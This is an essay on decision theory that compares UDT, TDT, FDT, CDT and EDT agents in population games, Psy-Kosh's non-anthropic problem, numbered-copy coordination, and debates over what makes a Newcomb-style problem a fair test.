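| 12.5% to 90% | Follow the signal | UDT agents |
| Above 90% | Always cooperate | CDT agents |

In the last row, surprisingly, the UDT share rises to about 90% and then hovers there. When UDT agents make up more than 90% of the population, an opponent is probably a copy even if the signal indicates otherwise. The UDT agents therefore ignore the signal, and CDT agents can exploit them as freely as if there were no signal.

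Topper's FDT agents avoided this outcome because they defected after an unfavourable signal, no matter how common their copies were. This oddity in his code makes them cooperate somewhat less with one another, but it also keeps CDT agents out of the population.

The range in which UDT agents spread narrows as signals become less accurate. At 75% accuracy, it runs from 50% to 75% of the population. It disappears at about 71% accuracy, and with any worse signal CDT agents do at least as well as UDT agents at every mixture.

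### Could TDT agents deter defectors?

In Dai's three-player game, the TDT agents see the third agent's code before they play. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the TDT agents decided to defect whenever the player submits a CDT agent. The CDT agent would then get 1 instead of 6, so the player would do better to submit a TDT agent and get 5.

If the player submits a CDT agent anyway, the TDT agents reduce their own expected payoffs from 2.5 to 1 each by carrying out their threat. The player might count on them to back down, as a driver in Chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window to force the other driver to swerve. Dai suggested that if only one agent can simulate the other's code, the simulated agent effectively moves first, however late it acts. But this would often give an advantage to the agent with less computing power. Yudkowsky doubted that there is any such fixed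 order, because both sides would want to go first, and he regarded the question as open.

Deterrence also needs somebody who responds to it. One reader imagined two universes full of TDT agents. In one, a TDT agent called Alice is born. In the other, a random mutation makes a newborn called Bob a CDT agent, although he looks like everybody else. Both play many Prisoner's Dilemmas against neighbours who can't tell which kind of agent they are facing, and Bob seems likely to have the happier life. No threat could have prevented his birth, because the mutation was random and didn't depend on what he would win.

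Yudkowsky also suggested, while stressing that he was very unsure, that TDT agents might set a minimum share of cooperators and all start defecting if the share fell below it. Members of a correlated minority large enough to trigger this response would then have a reason not to defect together. If they did, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, they would each get 1 instead of the 2 they would get if everyone cooperated. A CDT agent would defect regardless, because it treats everyone else's choices as fixed and its own choice makes almost no difference to the share.

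In a population game, TDT agents can limit how far CDT agents spread by cooperating only while their own share of the population is high. Suppose that TDT agents start at 99% and cooperate only while they make up at least 95% of the population. They stop cooperating after five generations, when their share is still 93%. If they use a threshold of one half instead, they stop after eleven generations, when their share is 36%. But agents with the higher threshold also lose the benefits of cooperation sooner, and they need reliable information about the population.

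Which policy is better depends on what agents can do with their winnings. Dai noted in 2009 that if defectors can use their gains to reproduce or gather resources, even one defector can start a chain reaction, so the share of TDT agents has to be close to 100% before cooperation is safe. A commenter in the 2023 discussion expected UDT agents to defect if the CDT agents could use an early lead to take over the world, but to cooperate if nothing happened after the game. In the second case, the CDT agents would do better, and the UDT agents would have no reason to prevent it.

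### Would a CDT agent want to change?

Dai argued in 2009 that a CDT agent has nothing to gain from becoming a TDT agent in hidden-code games, even though it would willingly bind itself to one-boxing. Supporters of logical decision theories often cite that willingness as evidence that other agents would want to become more like agents that follow these theories. But if a CDT agent can't give trustworthy evidence that it has become a TDT agent, others have to treat it the same way whether it has or not. Changing would only lead it to cooperate in games where it could have defected.

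Yudkowsky agreed that a pure CDT agent would modify itself to cooperate only with those who see its code after the change. He denied that this describes humans, many of whom feel some pull towards one-boxing without making any such calculation.

The puzzle matters to Dai because he thinks it removes a major argument for UDT, that every agent would want to adopt it. He said this in the 2023 discussion, though he does not claim that the puzzle refutes UDT. A CDT agent in a population of UDT agents has good reason to keep following CDT. Someone who does not yet follow UDT might be in the same position, and should then be careful about adopting it or handing decisions to an agent that follows it.

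One commenter asked how a CDT agent could know that it is one. If it isn't sure, it has to avoid any line of thought that might reveal it to be a UDT agent, whereas a UDT agent can examine its own reasoning freely. Another commenter replied that a CDT agent doesn't need to know its type, because evaluating acts by their causal effects makes it a CDT agent and is enough to make it defect. The first commenter granted that the agents can be specified this way, but thought that this excludes minds like ours, since people are often unsure how they make decisions and take that uncertainty into account. The reply seems right about the puzzle as Dai states it. The uncertainty matters more to a person deciding whether to adopt UDT, who may already reason too much like a UDT agent to benefit from not adopting it.

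Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a theory of learning agents called infra-Bayesianism, proposed a different approach in the same discussion. Her agents "haggle". Each starts by demanding its best possible payoff and gradually lowers its demands until some group of agents can guarantee its members what they demand. In the three-player puzzle, three identical hagglers all cooperate. If one lowers its demands much more slowly than the other two, those two may cooperate while the slow one defects. If all three lower their demands at very different speeds, everyone may defect.

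A CDT agent that became a haggler might therefore keep its advantage, provided it was a stubborn one. Kosoy claimed only that at least one kind of haggler would do no worse than CDT in this game. The work was unpublished, and she withdrew some of her earlier claims about it during the exchange.

How quickly a haggler gives way depends partly on its prior, the probabilities it starts with, and Kosoy held that no prior is best in every situation. She compared this to playing Chicken against a rock that always goes straight. Any sensible agent swerves, so the rock does better, and no decision theory can prevent that. Dai was not convinced by the comparison, because a rock is not a decision theory that an agent might consider abandoning. He thought the rest of her account of 2TDT-1CDT was plausible if the mathematics worked out, but said he would be unsatisfied if the choice of prior turned out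 to be arbitrary.

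## How should a copy decide once it has been picked or numbered?

In Dai's three-player game of 2009, only one of the three pairs that Omega might pick consists of two TDT agents. But a TDT agent that is picked is equally likely to face its copy or the CDT agent, because it belongs to two of the pairs, one with each. Being picked is therefore evidence about which pair Omega picked. In two puzzles from LessWrong, agents that respond to such evidence in the obvious way can do worse than if they had kept to a plan.

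### One decider or nine

In 2009 Yudkowsky described a dilemma in which copies of one person wake up in green or red rooms. Psy-Kosh, another LessWrong user, pointed out that the same difficulty arises without copying. *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* gives a simplified version. Ten people who all want to help African children go into separate rooms, and an organiser flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, one person at random becomes a "decider", and if it lands tails, nine do. The organiser tells each person only their own status, asks every decider to say "yea" or "nay", and then donates to a charity.

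| Coin | Deciders | Donation if all say "yea" | Donation if all say "nay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | $100 | $700 |
| Tails | 9 | $1,000 | $700 |

If the deciders disagree, the charity gets nothing.

Suppose the ten people can agree on a plan beforehand. A plan to say "yea" yields an average of 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550, and a plan to say "nay" yields $700, so they should agree on "nay".

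One of them then learns that she is a decider. She had a 90% chance of being one if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads, so she concludes that the coin is 90% likely to have landed tails. She now values "yea" at 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, which is more than $700. If every decider reasons this way, they all say "yea" and the charity gets $550 on average.

Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that one exists, or from one's place among other observers. Psy-Kosh's participants, however, are ordinary people who learn an ordinary fact. *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments* makes the same point with twenty people who draw balls from one of two urns. One urn holds 18 green balls and 2 red ones, and the other holds the reverse. If everyone with a green ball accepts a bet, the group wins $1 for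 each green ball and loses $3 for each red one. A plan to accept loses the group $20 on average, but someone who has just drawn a green ball expects the group to gain $5.60. In *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory*, Ape in the coat (2023) treats both puzzles as evidence that paradoxes of this kind also arise in ordinary probability theory.

### What the $910 leaves out

The decider's reasoning about the coin is right, because in every round nine of the ten people can guess the coin correctly from their own status. But on heads, the only decider is the one person who guesses wrong.

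One commenter found the mistake by following a participant called Charlie through 20 hypothetical rounds, half heads and half tails, in which Charlie is a decider the expected number of times.

| Charlie's status and the coin | Rounds | Total if deciders say "yea" | Total if deciders say "nay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider, tails | 9 | $9,000 | $6,300 |
| Decider, heads | 1 | $100 | $700 |
| Not a decider, tails | 1 | $1,000 | $700 |
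| Not a decider, heads | 9 | $900 | $6,300 |
| All rounds | 20 | $11,000 | $14,000 |

Saying "yea" gains $2,100 in the ten rounds where Charlie is a decider and loses $5,100 in the other ten. His figure of $910 is the average for only the rounds where he is a decider. To reach it, he has to assume that the other deciders reason as he does, but then they also reason that way in the ten rounds he left out.

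Charlie could instead hold the other deciders' choices fixed, as a CDT agent would, while still believing there is a 90% chance that the coin landed tails.

| What any other deciders say | Charlie says "yea" | Charlie says "nay" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yea" | $910 | $70 |
| "Nay" | $10 | $700 |

A CDT agent says "nay" if it expects the others to keep to the plan, and "yea" if it expects them to say "yea". It never compares $910 with $700, because the others behave differently in the two cases. If the others choose independently, "yea" becomes the better answer once each is more than about 71% likely to say it. CDT agents that update can therefore follow the best plan, but they can also settle on "yea", which averages $550.

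The paradox arises when an agent both updates on being a decider and treats the other deciders' choices as following its own. Each step gives extra weight to tails because tails has nine deciders, so the agent counts them twice. Some readers proposed dividing credit for the donation equally among the deciders. "Yea" is then worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 and "nay" is worth $140, the same ratio as $550 to $700. Yudkowsky attributes a similar suggestion to Nick Bostrom but found it distasteful. Dividing credit gives the right answer here, but each decider seems to control more than a ninth of the donation, since a single dissenter costs the charity all of it.

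The decider's sum would be correct if the organiser made a separate donation for each decider. Saying "yea" would then yield an average of 0.5 × 9 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $4,550 per round, and saying "nay" would yield $3,500. These are five times $910 and $700, because an average round has five deciders. So whether being picked should count in favour of "yea" depends on whether the payoff grows with the number of people picked.

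### Deciding without updating

UDT1, the original version of updateless decision theory, chooses "nay". As LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, UDT1 leaves the agent's observations out of the expected utility calculation. The agent therefore still counts the rounds in which it isn't a decider, and compares $550 for "yea" with $700 for "nay".

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) also tries to find the right decision without settling what probabilities a copy should assign. His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she doesn't remember any earlier waking. "Halfers" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2. "Thirders" say 1/3, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads.

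Armstrong offers Beauty a coupon at each waking that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She will pay the same price x every time, since she cannot tell her wakings apart. If she wants to maximise the total money made, her expected gain is

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 1.5x

so she should buy at any price below £2/3, as a thirder would. If she cares about the average gain per waking, it is

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x

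and she should pay at most £1/2, as a halfer would. Both calculations give the coin a probability of 1/2. Only her goal differs.

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory extends this method to agents that may not be identical. An agent using it looks for "self-confirming linkings", restrictions on the agents' joint choices that hold if all the agents believe them. For two identical agents, "we will decide alike" is self-confirming, but "we will decide differently" is not, because they would make the same choice even if both believed it. The agent accepts such a linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility using the probabilities an outside observer would assign. In Psy-Kosh's problem, it links the deciders' answers and gives each side of the coin a probability of 1/2, which again favours "nay".

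The theory covers near-copies, such as the children in Omega's population games, less fully. In one of Armstrong's examples, all profits go to a cause the agents share, but each agent has a 50% chance of valuing the coupon at 5p more than its face value. The agents can link their choices at prices below £2/3 or more than 5p above it. Between those prices they cannot, because an agent that liked the coupon would buy it and one that didn't would refuse. Armstrong leaves open how to handle links that are only probable, and how agents that differ should divide the gains from cooperating.

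### Copies numbered 1 and 2

In 2010 Dai found a case that UDT1 can't handle, even though nobody in it learns anything that should change a probability. Omega copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each copy then chooses A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing otherwise.

When copy 1 runs UDT1, it considers what would follow if the program answered A to the input "1". If copy 2 would also answer A, then by symmetry copy 2 would match a choice of B too, and the agent would conclude that it gets nothing whatever it does, which is clearly wrong. If copy 2 would answer B instead, A and B both seem to earn $10, so copy 1 may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so neither gets anything.

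If each copy tossed its own coin, their choices would differ half the time and they would average $5. They can do better by using their numbers. Under UDT1.1, Dai's revised theory, an agent first compares complete policies without considering its own number.

| Choice if number 1 | Choice if number 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies tie. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way and settle on the same policy. Each then looks up its own act in that policy. In UDT1 the tie was between acts, so breaking it the same way gave both copies the same act. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) states the procedure formally. The agent calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, chooses the best one, and only then applies it to the input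 it has received.

UDT1 was good enough for Psy-Kosh's problem because only one input, "you are a decider", calls for a choice. The numbered copies, however, have to coordinate their responses to two different inputs.

#### Is the new version necessary?

One reader matched 1 with A and 2 with B, and expected his copy to think of the same thing. Dai replied that the right answer to this puzzle is easy, and that he was looking for an algorithm that would solve it along with every other decision problem. Another commenter argued that a designer could give a UDT1 agent beliefs about its own outputs that would lead it to the right choices. A critic called this cheating, since the designer would have to work out the solution first.

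Vladimir Nesov objected that the puzzle is essentially a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the two players' moves no longer share a label such as "cooperate". He thought it shouldn't matter whether Omega asked the numbered copies to give different answers or the same one. He is right that the difference is superficial, because swapping the names of copy 2's options turns one game into the other. Yet UDT1 can succeed when the answers have to match, since two copies that break a tie the same way get the prize. Its success depends on how Omega labels the options, whereas UDT1.1 succeeds under either labelling.

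Nesov proposed that each player should reason about how the other reasons about it, whether the players are copies or run different programs. Dai did not see how such mutual prediction could work, and asked how it would solve the numbered game.

Dai claimed to have fixed the problem only for agents with the same source code and preferences. One reader asked what would happen if Omega instead labelled two different programs ♠ and ♣. The programs might order the symbols differently, so they would have no reliable way to break the tie.

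### Plans in population games

Suppose Omega draws pairs from a population, shows the players each other's code and numbers them 1 and 2 at random. A lone defector gets 8 children and the cooperator gets none. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If two copies follow the rule that number 1 cooperates and number 2 defects, they average 4 children each, compared with 3 if they always cooperate. Without numbers, the best they can do is cooperate with probability 3/4, which averages 3.25.

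Selection therefore favours the policy that uses the numbers, but under that policy number 1 has no children, and it could have one by defecting. If every copy numbered 1 cares only about its own children and abandons the policy when it learns its number, the type's fertility among its own kind falls from 4 to 1. A UDT1.1 agent keeps to the policy because it still takes into account that it might have been number 2.

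Being picked can mislead agents in a similar way. Suppose the payoffs in Dai's three-player game are changed to 6, 5, 3 and 0, and the two TDT agents want to maximise their combined winnings. If they cooperate, they win 10 when Omega picks both and nothing otherwise, an average of 3.33. If they defect, they average 4, so defecting is the better plan. But an agent that has been picked assigns a probability of 1/2 to having met its copy. If it then counts the winnings of both, it values cooperating at 5 and defecting at 4.5, so it cooperates.

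An agent that cares only about its own winnings would have compared 2.5 with 3 and defected. Updating on being picked does no harm here if each agent counts only its own payoff. It also does no harm in the earlier fertility calculations, which are already averages per pick.

### The case for updating

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that the rules for anthropic updating are independently justified as rules about evidence, and that working badly with EDT does not refute them. Psy-Kosh's problem supports this. Anyone who denies that a decider should be 90% confident of tails has to explain why nine people out of ten are right in every round when deciders guess tails and everyone else guesses heads. If the organiser paid each person a dollar for a correct guess, this would be the best plan, and an updateless agent would adopt it too, since a policy can still respond to observations.

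Updating can also be combined with a different decision theory. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, build on an earlier result by Piccione and Rubinstein. If choices are linked only through exact copies and agents update as thirders do, the best prior plan is always compatible with CDT. For example, Charlie found no reason to depart from "nay" when holding the other deciders' choices fixed. But saying "yea" was also stable, so compatibility with CDT doesn't guarantee that agents will follow the best plan.

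Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors and imperfect copies, partly by having the agent allow that it may be a simulation. Their methods require the others' behaviour to vary continuously with the agent's policy. If that behaviour changes abruptly, in some problems no reasonable way of updating always makes CDT compatible with the best plan.

They also caution that the best plan can depend on when the agent makes it. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem relies on the agent's DNA at birth, a CDT agent that makes its plan any time after that still plans to take both boxes. Their own standard is the policy that EDT would favour in advance.

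In a population game, a CDT agent that updates and says "nay" earns the same as a UDT agent that says "nay" without updating, so the game's results can't distinguish them. The results are evidence against a way of updating only if updating that way leads agents to abandon a plan that would have served them better.

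## When is such a game a fair test?

Anyone can design a game that a favourite decision theory wins. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, which LessWrong user drnickbone posted in 2012, includes a game called Discrimination, in which Omega puts $1 million in box B unless it detects that the agent runs TDT. A reader designed a game that favours an absurd theory, whose followers take whichever option comes first alphabetically. Omega gives these agents $1,000 and tortures everyone else for a year. They do better than the followers of any other theory, but that is no reason to think they choose well.

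A population game must meet some standard of fairness before its results can count for or against a theory. Even Newcomb's problem is fair by some proposed standards and unfair by others.

### Acts, choices and algorithms

The narrowest standard counts a game as fair only if payoffs depend solely on the act the agent performs. Yudkowsky calls such problems "action-determined" and argues that no agent can do better on them than a CDT agent. Newcomb's problem fails this standard because Omega fills the box based on a choice the agent has not yet made.

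Yudkowsky's own standard is broader. It requires a problem to be "decision-determined", which means that the rules may depend on the sort of choice the agent makes, but not on its algorithm, name or genes. Newcomb's problem meets this standard because its rules depend only on the agent's choice, both when Omega fills the box and when the agent picks. An agent that one-boxes gets the same amount whether its reason is good or silly. The problem still meets the standard if the predictor makes mistakes, provided that it is equally reliable with every algorithm. Nozick's original version doesn't quite meet it, because his predictor leaves box B empty if it foresees that the agent will decide by tossing a coin.

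Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Fair problem class* (2017) lets payoffs depend on policies as well as choices. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly allow outcomes to depend on what the agent would have done in situations that never arise. The Transparent Newcomb Problem needs this extension, because an agent that sees an empty box gets less money because of what it would have done if the box had been full.

The players' winnings alone can't show whether a game meets this standard. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines. Everyone who chose vaccine A was ill for a week, and the few who chose vaccine B were ill for a month. People with a certain gene would have been ill for only a day after taking B, but by coincidence none of them tried it, so B looks worse.

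The same problem can arise in a population game. If only TDT and CDT agents play Newcomb's problem, an Omega that predicts choices produces the same winnings as an Omega that fills the box only for TDT agents. Adding a program that always one-boxes would reveal the difference, since the program would get $1 million from the first Omega and nothing from the second.

### Omega simulates a TDT agent

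The first of drnickbone's problems seems to meet Yudkowsky's standard but puts TDT agents at a disadvantage. Omega announces that before the player came in, it simulated a TDT agent facing this problem. Omega put $1 million in box B if the simulated agent one-boxed and left the box empty if the agent two-boxed. Box A holds $1,000 either way.

A TDT agent treats its choice as linked to the simulated agent's, so it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. Any other agent can work out that the simulated agent one-boxed, and then take both boxes and get $1,001,000. Even EDT agents, who one-box in the ordinary version, can do this.

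| Player | If it takes only box B | If it takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| TDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Any other agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The gap grows if Omega puts more in box A. If box A holds just under $1 million, the other agents get almost twice as much as the TDT agent. Suppose agents have children in proportion to their winnings, and two-boxers start as 1% of a population of TDT agents. The two-boxers need about 4,600 generations to reach half the population with the original prizes, but only about seven if box A holds $900,000. Unlike the two-boxers who faced the majority-guessing predictor, they keep finding full boxes, because Omega simulates a TDT agent even after the last real one has died out.

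According to drnickbone, this problem is at least as fair as Newcomb's, because the reward depends on which boxes the player takes and not on how it decides. One reader objected that Omega discriminates less obviously, by making the contents of box B depend on the player's choice only if the player runs TDT. Another agreed but thought this was the point of the example, because the problem satisfies Yudkowsky's definition of fairness and still acts like an unfair test. A third pointed out that every agent except a TDT agent knows it is not the one in the simulation. TDT agents lack this information because they run TDT, whatever they decide.

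The critics seem to be right that the problem is unfair but wrong about the definition, because Omega's rules don't depend on which algorithm the player uses. But Yudkowsky's argument for his standard also assumed that every agent faces the same mapping from choices to outcomes, so that an agent who knows the mapping can pick the best outcome. This game has two mappings, one in each row of the table. A stricter standard would require the same output to earn the same payoff whichever theory produces it, after accounting for everything the output implies about copies and simulations.

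This standard may be hard to apply. One reader suggested that it is unfair for Omega to simulate a particular theory rather than the player, but noted that a calculation Omega runs might amount to simulating TDT even if TDT appears nowhere in it.

#### Every theory has a problem of its own

In drnickbone's second problem, Omega offers ten numbered boxes, one of which holds $1 million, and the player may take only one. Omega has simulated a TDT agent many times and put the money in the box that the agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tie, Omega uses the one with the lowest number. A TDT agent's best strategy is to choose each box with probability 1/10. All the boxes then tie, so the money goes in box 1 and the TDT agent wins $100,000 on average. Every other agent takes box 1 and gets $1 million.

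Omega could replace TDT in this problem with any other theory. A reader concluded that there may be no best decision theory, much as Gödel showed that no consistent set of axioms that a computer could list proves every truth of arithmetic. Others replied that if every theory fails its own version of the problem, these versions can't be used to rank theories, and one theory might still do best on all other problems.

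Omega can work against the player without favouring any theory. In a variant from Vladimir Nesov, Omega simulates the actual player and puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulation did not choose. Whatever theory it follows, an agent gets nothing if it is predictable and wins the $100 half the time if it picks at random.

#### Equal treatment with unequal winnings

Another variant gives both theories an equal chance of being in the simulation. Omega tosses a fair coin and simulates a CDT agent on heads or a TDT agent on tails. As before, box B is full only if the simulated agent one-boxed. TDT agents one-box and average $500,000. CDT agents two-box and average $501,000. (The comment describing the variant gives the second figure as $500,500, which is too low.)

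Omega treats the two theories alike, and the CDT agents still come out ahead. But as one reader pointed out, they are making an expensive mistake. If CDT recommended one-boxing, box B would be full after either toss and CDT agents would get $1,000,000. Their two-boxing therefore costs agents in both groups an average of about half a million dollars each. The TDT agents' one-boxing raises everyone's average winnings by about the same amount, because everybody would get $1,000 if TDT recommended two-boxing too.

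The CDT agents are free riders, like the DefectBots in the three-player game. Even when Omega is impartial, some agents can earn more than others by benefiting from the others' choices. One commenter defined unfair problems as those in which winning as much as possible differs from winning more than any other agent could. By that definition, impartial rules do not guarantee a fair test.

### Can a variant of TDT escape?

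One response from readers was to imagine TDT-prime, which is the same as TDT except that it does not count as a duplicate of the agent Omega simulated. TDT-prime knows that the simulated agent will one-box, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

A commenter made this concrete with two programs, Alice and Bob, which differ only in a source-code comment giving their name. Omega reveals that it simulated Alice. The real Alice can't distinguish her situation from the simulation's, so she one-boxes. Bob sees that the simulated program has a different name, so he two-boxes, and he learns nothing from this about what Alice does.

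If this small difference also led Alice and Bob to defect against each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma, they would be no better than CliqueBots, which cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. The commenter argued that they would still cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each faces a program identical to itself apart from the name, so both face the same problem. In Omega's game, Alice faces a simulation of herself, while Bob faces a simulation of someone else. Bob therefore has to consider whether Alice is in the same situation as he is, as well as whether she reasons as he does.

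This escape depends on how much Omega reveals. If it says only that it simulated some TDT agent, Bob might be that agent himself, so he has to one-box. The participants also disagreed about how different the programs have to be. One thought that a version of TDT that first converted every dollar amount into yen could still prove that its choice matched the simulation's. Changing the code only changes which program is at a disadvantage, because every variant does worse than the others when Omega simulates that variant.

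The example of Alice and Bob is also relevant to LDT-Prime, the slightly altered agent that defects against 99 LDT agents and does as well as a CDT agent. By the commenter's reasoning, LDT-Prime's different code would not by itself justify defecting, because a Prisoner's Dilemma between near-copies is symmetrical.

### The $20 bill and the orphanage

Supporters of LDT have argued that an agent loses nothing by switching to it from CDT, because LDT does well on every fair problem that CDT handles and on others too. Yudkowsky discusses the hidden-code tournament as a possible counterexample. The CDT agent has one more LDT opponent than the LDT agents have, so he first evens the comparison by having each contestant face the same 98 LDT agents. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a CDT agent then gets 294 and an LDT agent gets 196.

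Yudkowsky replies that the contestants still don't face the same challenge. If the LDT agent defected, its 98 opponents would too, and it would get 98. The CDT agent's opponents cooperate even though it defects.

He compares this to a CDT agent and an LDT agent each finding a $20 bill in the street. Two days earlier, Omega bombed an orphanage if the LDT algorithm's output in this situation is to pick up the bill. The LDT agent leaves the money alone. The CDT agent takes it and remarks that Omega has already gone, so the $20 was there for anyone who passed by. The test looks fair to the CDT agent because both agents could have performed the same physical act for the same reward, but it looks unfair to the LDT agent because Omega penalizes one algorithm's output and not the identical output of another.

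The comparison explains why an LDT agent might reject the tournament as a test, but it makes the tournament look more contrived than it is. Omega singles out LDT in the orphanage case, as it singles out TDT in Discrimination. Nobody needs to single out LDT in the tournament, because LDT agents face opponents that mirror them as a result of LDT being common. The same would happen in any large population that had mostly adopted LDT. Yudkowsky grants that the scenario seems natural or realistic in some sense.

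He also concedes that the orphanage case, taken at face value, technically refutes the claim that LDT agents end up rich on a strictly larger class of fair problems than CDT agents do, because the CDT agent ends up with $20 more on a problem that is fair by CDT's standard. A supporter of LDT can still say that it does best on problems that are fair by its own standard, but a supporter of CDT can say the same about CDT.

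Causal decision theorists and LDT agents therefore disagree about which game is fair. A causal decision theorist accepts the tournament but objects that Newcomb's Omega rewards one-boxers in advance. An LDT agent accepts Newcomb's problem and objects instead to its opponents in the tournament.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Philosophers argued about fairness long before anyone proposed TDT. In 1981, Lewis reported that one-boxers taunted two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" He answered that the predictor had set out to reward irrationality in advance. A two-boxer never has the chance to win a million, so its poverty isn't evidence that it chose badly.

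Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), develops this reply with a game called Bluecomb. An observer puts $1 million in the opaque box if the player has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and gets $1 million. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and gets $1,000. Blue is richer but wastes $1,000 a month, while Green could not have done better. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar. Suppose the predictor scans brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. One-boxers are then rich because they have the property, not because they choose well.

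According to Wells, a comparison of winnings is evidence about rationality only if the players have equal opportunities, meaning that nothing outside their causal control systematically favours one group. Newcomb's problem fails this standard because one-boxers usually find a full box and two-boxers usually find an empty one.

How close the analogy is depends on whether the predictor's evidence can be separated from the choice. In a population that played Bluecomb, a blue-eyed mutant that two-boxed would get $1,001,000, and its descendants would take over. The same would happen in Newcomb's problem if a two-boxer could inherit the neural property, but the predictor would then become unreliable. If Omega simulates all of an agent's deliberation, a mutant usually can't get both the million and the thousand. Wells could still answer that the two-boxer has no opportunity to win the million when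 it chooses. But in this case it lacks the opportunity because of how it chooses, rather than because of a trait like Green's eye color.

#### A case against EDT

Lewis looked for a case that would let him turn the taunt against his opponents, and concluded that there was none. He reasoned that if an EDT agent were certain that somebody had richly rewarded a choice in advance, EDT would recommend that choice. Wells offers a case in which nobody rewards any choice in advance.

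A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying does not change the contents. A predictor has already predicted whether the agent will pay, and has set a light based on the prediction and the contents. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expected the agent not to pay. It is off if the box holds the invoice and the predictor expected the agent to pay. In the other two cases, the predictor sets the light by tossing a coin. The agent can look at the light before it chooses, or pay $2,000 to avoid looking.

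With a perfect predictor, an EDT agent assigns these expected gains, leaving out the $2,000 fee.

| What the agent has seen | Paying for the box | Taking it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Nothing | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

If the light is on and the agent pays, the predictor must have expected it to pay, and when the predictor expects that, the light is never on if the box holds the invoice. Paying is therefore evidence that the agent will get the cheque. If the agent takes the box for free, the chance of a cheque is only two-thirds. Similar reasoning applies when the light is off, so an EDT agent that looks will pay for the box whatever it sees. It knows this beforehand and would rather take the box for free, so it pays $2,000 not to look and loses $1,000 a month on average. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free anyway and gains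 $1,000 a month. Wells argues that both agents have the same opportunities because a fair coin determines what is in the box.

One could object that EDT agents lose money only because they can't commit to taking the box for free after looking. Wells replies that CDT agents can't commit either, and yet they do better. But the objection does identify the source of the loss. An agent that used EDT to choose a whole policy in advance would take the box for free whatever the light showed, and would gain as much as the CDT agent. So if the example works, it counts against EDT agents that update on what they see.

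Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, argues in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells's example does not describe a decision problem in which the example's main claim is true. He derives four possible problems from the example and argues that in each of them, EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's. If he is right, two-boxers can't use the example to show that EDT leaves its followers poorer than CDT does.

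Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, had already criticised the two-boxers' defence that they had no opportunity to get rich. In a Frankfurt case, an agent does something for its own reasons, but a standby device would have made it do the same thing if it had been about to choose otherwise. Philosophers who use these cases typically claim that the agent had no opportunity to do anything else. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this claim can't consistently use the two-boxers' defence. His argument has no force against a two-boxer who rejects the claim.

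### Schwarz's objection

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz questions whether the success of a theory's followers is a good test of the theory, because the result depends on which agents one compares. In the Transparent Newcomb Problem, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers among agents who see two full boxes, and also among agents who see that box B is empty. Among people already being blackmailed for a small sum, those who pay do better than those who refuse and face ruin. FDT agents do better only if one also counts how often each type of agent ends up in each situation. For instance, an agent known to refuse blackmailers is rarely blackmailed.

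A population game always counts these differences, because it adds up everything that happens to each type. Schwarz agrees that counting them makes sense if they result from the agent's own dispositions. The question is then which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent to give it the best life. He adds that the answer depends on the environment, since somebody might be punishing FDT agents, and he doubts that the answer settles what is rational. In a later comment he grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. He admits he can't prove that his test is better.

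His example Procreation has the same structure as the simulated TDT agent. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist. He values existing even in misery, so FDT recommends having children, while a CDT agent in his position has none and lives a much better life. If Omega scored this game by offspring, the FDT agents would win.

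Schwarz also examines Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of fairness. They claim that neither CDT nor EDT ever does better than FDT in a fair dilemma, provided that the agent has accurate beliefs. A dilemma is fair in their sense if its outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in that dilemma. Schwarz asks what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often outperform FDT. A causal decision theorist will say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control, so the problem isn't fair. Schwarz can see a vague reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems over the long run, but he considers it tailored to FDT. He knows of no independent criterion by which FDT always wins.

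The tournament and the simulated TDT agent support him on this point. Whether two agents faced the same game depends on whether an agent's choice makes a difference through its copies, and CDT and LDT disagree about that. For this reason, some readers of drnickbone's post cared less about the definition. One thought it more important to find out which problems agents will actually face.

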